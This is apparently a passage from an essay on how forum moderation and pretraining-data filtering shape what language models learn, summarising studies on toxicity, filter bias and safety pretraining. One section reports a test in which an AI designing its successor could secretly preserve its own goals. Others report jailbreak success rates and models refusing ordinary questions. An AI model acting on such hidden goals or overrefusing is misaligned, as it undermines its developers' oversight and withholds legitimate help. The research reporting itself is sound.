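A learner who watched only the first member would infer too broad a rule, and one who watched only the second would infer no rule. To correct for this, the learner would have to know how much each person minds being removed and how likely they think it is. Vague rules and unpredictable moderators probably make cautious members hold back more, which would make the rules look stricter than they are.

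People also change after a removal, so their comments don't all reflect the same understanding of the rules. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* examined this on ChangeMyView, where moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. A simple comparison of people's comments before and after a removal could mislead, because someone who broke a rule in a burst of anger may calm down even without the removal.

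The researchers addressed this problem by using the delay before removal, which was more than two hours in about 40% of cases. Some people posted another comment during the delay. The researchers compared that comment with the person's first one after the removal. They then made the same comparison, at about the same time after the violation, for someone whose comment was removed slightly later. If people were simply calming down, both groups should have improved equally.

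People whose comments had been removed broke fewer rules in their next comment than this comparison predicted. This held in the thread where the removal happened (1,139 matched pairs) and in other threads (775 pairs). People also swore less and won more deltas, the measure of persuasiveness, after a removal, but the researchers found no evidence that the removal caused either change.

This is good evidence that people adapt, at least briefly, but it doesn't show what they learned. The study counted a comment as breaking a rule only if moderators removed it, so someone who learned to phrase insults less conspicuously would also seem to have improved. It couldn't count comments that people decided not to post, and it included only one comment before and one after each removal.

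A researcher could use a similar design to study the rules themselves by looking at which kinds of comment people stop posting after a removal. If they stop posting insults but keep making jokes about spelling, they probably think the insult was why the comment was removed. Their guess may be wrong, but similar guesses from many people would suggest a rule worth checking with the moderators.

Some people leave instead of adapting. On ChangeMyView, people who had a comment removed were somewhat more likely to stop posting there than other members, even after the researchers accounted for how active they had been. If the people who most enjoy jokes about spelling leave a forum that forbids them, the members who remain may have little wish to make such jokes. A learner who inferred the members' rewards from those who stayed would then mistake the effect of the rule for the members' own preferences.

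## Training language models on filtered text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and it has usually been filtered twice, first by moderators who removed posts from their sites and then by developers who removed more before training the model. Text is called a **filtered corpus** if some of it was removed before anyone learned from it.

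Moderators usually remove too little, as on the invented forum, where 4,500 of the 99,400 surviving comments break the rule. Developers filtering training text can easily remove too much. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, dropped every page containing any word on a list of obscene or offensive terms.

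Suppose such a list includes "idiot". In the earlier example, 1,000 of the invented forum's comments contained the word and moderators removed 60. A model trained on the surviving comments would still have 940 with the word in its training data, most of them violations. Filtering with the word list would remove all 1,000, including the 400 that the forum allows.

The list also removes everything else on the page. If those 940 comments appeared at random in threads of 50 comments, about 38% of threads would contain at least one, and the model would lose every comment in those threads. (Insults tend to come in bunches, so the real share would be lower.)

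### What developers remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and identified eight filtering strategies. Some developers block words or websites, some use a classifier that detects toxic text, and others keep text that resembles a source they consider good. One such source, OpenWebText, consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. Reddit's voters have therefore influenced which parts of the wider web some models learn from.

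Recent reports seldom give enough detail to reproduce the filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, mentions automated removal of sexual material and personal data, and promises more specific filters for individual harms. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove only a small amount of harmful text. Classifiers can remove more, and *Position* (2026), a paper on how people could misuse safety techniques, warns that a classifier could cut a whole viewpoint out of a model's training text.

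Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried seven filters on samples of web text and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The table gives four of the results. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
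| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The sexual word list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, so much of the gap may come from removing pornography. The study counted the people a text mentions, so it can't show whose writing the filters remove.

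The filter based on Wikipedia removed more mentions of men. It was also a poor safety filter, discarding 15% of the sentences but keeping about nine in ten of those that other filters had marked as toxic.

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the ones that pretraining filters had flagged. This probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences that automated systems disagreed about.

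The follow-up also found that the sexual word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the list must remove a smaller share of all such sentences. But because the list ignores context, a support forum for transgender people could still lose many of its pages even if its members followed all its rules.

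### When one side of the boundary is missing

Work on Gold's theorem showed that a learner who sees only permitted examples may learn to produce more of them without learning exactly what is forbidden. A language model trained on a filtered corpus has a similar problem, because the corpus doesn't show whether a kind of text is scarce because developers removed it or because people rarely write it.

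The model may also be able to work out what is missing. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a small set of drugs and effects. They classed a statement that drug B leads to heart failure as harmless, since a patient might need to know it, but classed a statement that starts from heart failure and names a drug to cause it as harmful, since it would help a poisoner.

The researchers removed every harmful statement from a small model's training text and later trained it to refuse harmful requests. When they wrote the first word of its answer themselves, the model still gave harmful information 31% of the time. After further training on harmless data, the figure was 43%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%.

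Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators produced unsafe images even when a filter had found none in their training data. It attributes this mainly to the models' ability to combine individually safe elements.

Filtering could change what a model writes, what it can recognise and what it values, and each of these needs its own test. Someone who had learned English only from polite letters would write politely but might not notice an insult. Being able to recognise insults also doesn't guarantee that a person won't use them. To test a model's values, we would have to see which choices it makes in unfamiliar situations, and whether it keeps making them when later training encourages the opposite.

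### Toxic text

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on text filtered in different ways. They used Perspective to score toxicity. On C4, their mildest toxicity filter removed about 2% of the text and their strictest removed 39%.

Models trained on more strictly filtered text wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity, even though the researchers trained every model on labelled toxic and non-toxic examples before testing recognition. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on text from a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic text.

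Filtering also made the models worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 2.7% on average with the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues point out that this may be because the models had less training text. But that can't explain all their results, because the reverse filter also removed text, and models trained with it did better.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

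They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model writes. Another was direct preference optimization, which DGRO uses to train a model on a community's accepted replies.

The table shows some of the results. ToxiGen contains passages about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished passages that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower numbers are better throughout.

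| Training text | Later adjustment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41 | 31 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 50 | 46 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36 | 25 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16 | 20 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 20 | 13 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8 | 14 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference optimization | 39 | 30 | 2.71 |
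| 10% 4chan | Preference optimization | 27 | 13 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before any adjustment, but usually less toxic afterwards. The fairest comparisons are between models with similar prediction errors, because strong steering makes a model worse overall. Medium steering harmed the 4chan model's general performance about as much as strong steering harmed the clean model's. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but no less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With preference optimization, it was clearly less toxic on both.

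Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts. If each concept *i* corresponds to a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1 in the model's internal activity, they define its entanglement as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*.

An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others. If it is 0.8, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction of another concept, possibly a useful one such as anger in fiction. In a tiny artificial network that had to represent more kinds of sequence than it had dimensions, adding examples of a rare kind reduced that kind's entanglement.

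The evidence from the language models is weaker. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on clean text, though more of the 4chan model's classifiers reached high accuracy.

Above 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. The researchers also attacked both strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance.

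These results don't show that developers should welcome the violations that moderators miss. Posts from 4chan are overwhelmingly toxic and come from one source with a recognisable style, so a model can easily distinguish them from the clean text. On the invented forum, missed violations are scattered among acceptable comments, often in the same threads, and a model may learn that they are normal there.

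### A missing subject

Toxicity can appear in text about any subject, so filtering out a subject may have quite different effects from filtering out toxicity. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from models' training text while keeping related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

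They compared removing whole documents with removing tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. A classifier identified the medical tokens. In one version of token removal, the model could read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

Replacing tokens removed the most medical ability. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the largest model trained with replaced tokens at predicting medical text. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering affected larger models more.

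The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity identified medical text almost as well for filtered models as for unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models got bigger.

The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. On new medical questions, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model that could read medical tokens refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

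This seems to conflict with the results on toxicity, but Rathi and Radford offer an explanation. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary only has to refuse when a question looks unfamiliar. Toxic comments are mostly made of familiar words, so a model has to learn how people use those words to hurt each other. In support of this, the filtered models could recognise that medical text was unfamiliar but struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

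If this explanation is right, the effect of filtering depends on the kind of rule. A model could learn to avoid medical advice on a forum that bans the whole subject, even if it had never read any. It would have much more trouble on a forum that allows general information about a drug but forbids telling someone what dose to take, because it couldn't tell the two apart. A ban on jokes about spelling would also be hard to learn from filtered text, since the jokes use the same words as helpful corrections.

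### Good examples and values

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to testing values. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then gave them thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor could either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals.

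The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. They trained two more models on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of artificial documents showed AI systems making good choices, and the other showed them making bad ones.

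| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the artificial documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The low figure in the last column shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers from the documents. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had little preference either way, and the bad examples may only have removed a slight preference.

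The filter removed most discussion of AI, including descriptions of good behaviour, so the comparison with filtering isn't quite between good and bad examples. Many of the added documents described an AI system considering a bad action and explained why it chose another, so they showed both acceptable and unacceptable actions and identified which was which.

The good examples still had an effect after the researchers trained all the models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with added bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

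A preference that survives later training is some evidence of a value, but the models only had to choose between two written options. A model might identify the answer expected of an AI assistant without acting that way when it has tools and a long task. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition.

### Labelling bad examples

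Developers could keep bad examples but label them, so that a model learns about both sides of a boundary without treating them alike. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried several versions of this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them further on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and retested them.

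| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and careful rewritings of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The above, with refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above, with explanations of why things are harmful | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Each later step gave it more information about harmful material, through text that explained or rejected that material. Rewriting may be enough for some purposes, since *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also found that rewriting toxic text made models much less toxic with little loss of ability.

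Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting warning markers into unsafe text. Adding the markers only during later training left it at about 30%. But each of their steps changed the text as well as the labels, so we can't tell how much the labels alone contributed.

*Beyond Safe Data* provides a cleaner test by comparing two models trained on the same text. The first was trained throughout with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so, while the second was given verdicts only in later training. The first model caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the second, although its precision was lower, at 95% rather than 98%. It was also harder to trick into giving harmful answers, and the advantage held for models of up to 4 billion parameters.

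The labels improved the model's recognition and behaviour but didn't give it values that withstood determined retraining. When the researchers trained it on harmful answers, attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time without protections, and 7% of the time when the developer mixed in some safety examples and controlled how the model started its replies.

Evidence is limited on whether labelled examples could fully replace unlabelled ones. Li and colleagues compared their 4chan model with one trained on text in which each passage was labelled as toxic or not. When they guided both models only with prompts, the model trained on labelled text was less toxic on ToxiGen (19 compared with 29) but more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (30 compared with 25).

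A model trained on labels also learns the labeller's mistakes. The verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* came from a small classifier called Qwen3Guard. When Stranisci and colleagues tested a larger version, it flagged 68% of their sentences about transgender people and 44% of those about cisgender people. A model trained on such verdicts might learn to treat the topic of transgender people as unsafe in itself.

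To teach a model one forum's rules, a developer would need labels based on that forum's own decisions. Marking every surviving comment "safe" would mislabel the violations that moderators missed, so it would be better to label only the comments they had examined and leave the rest unlabeled.
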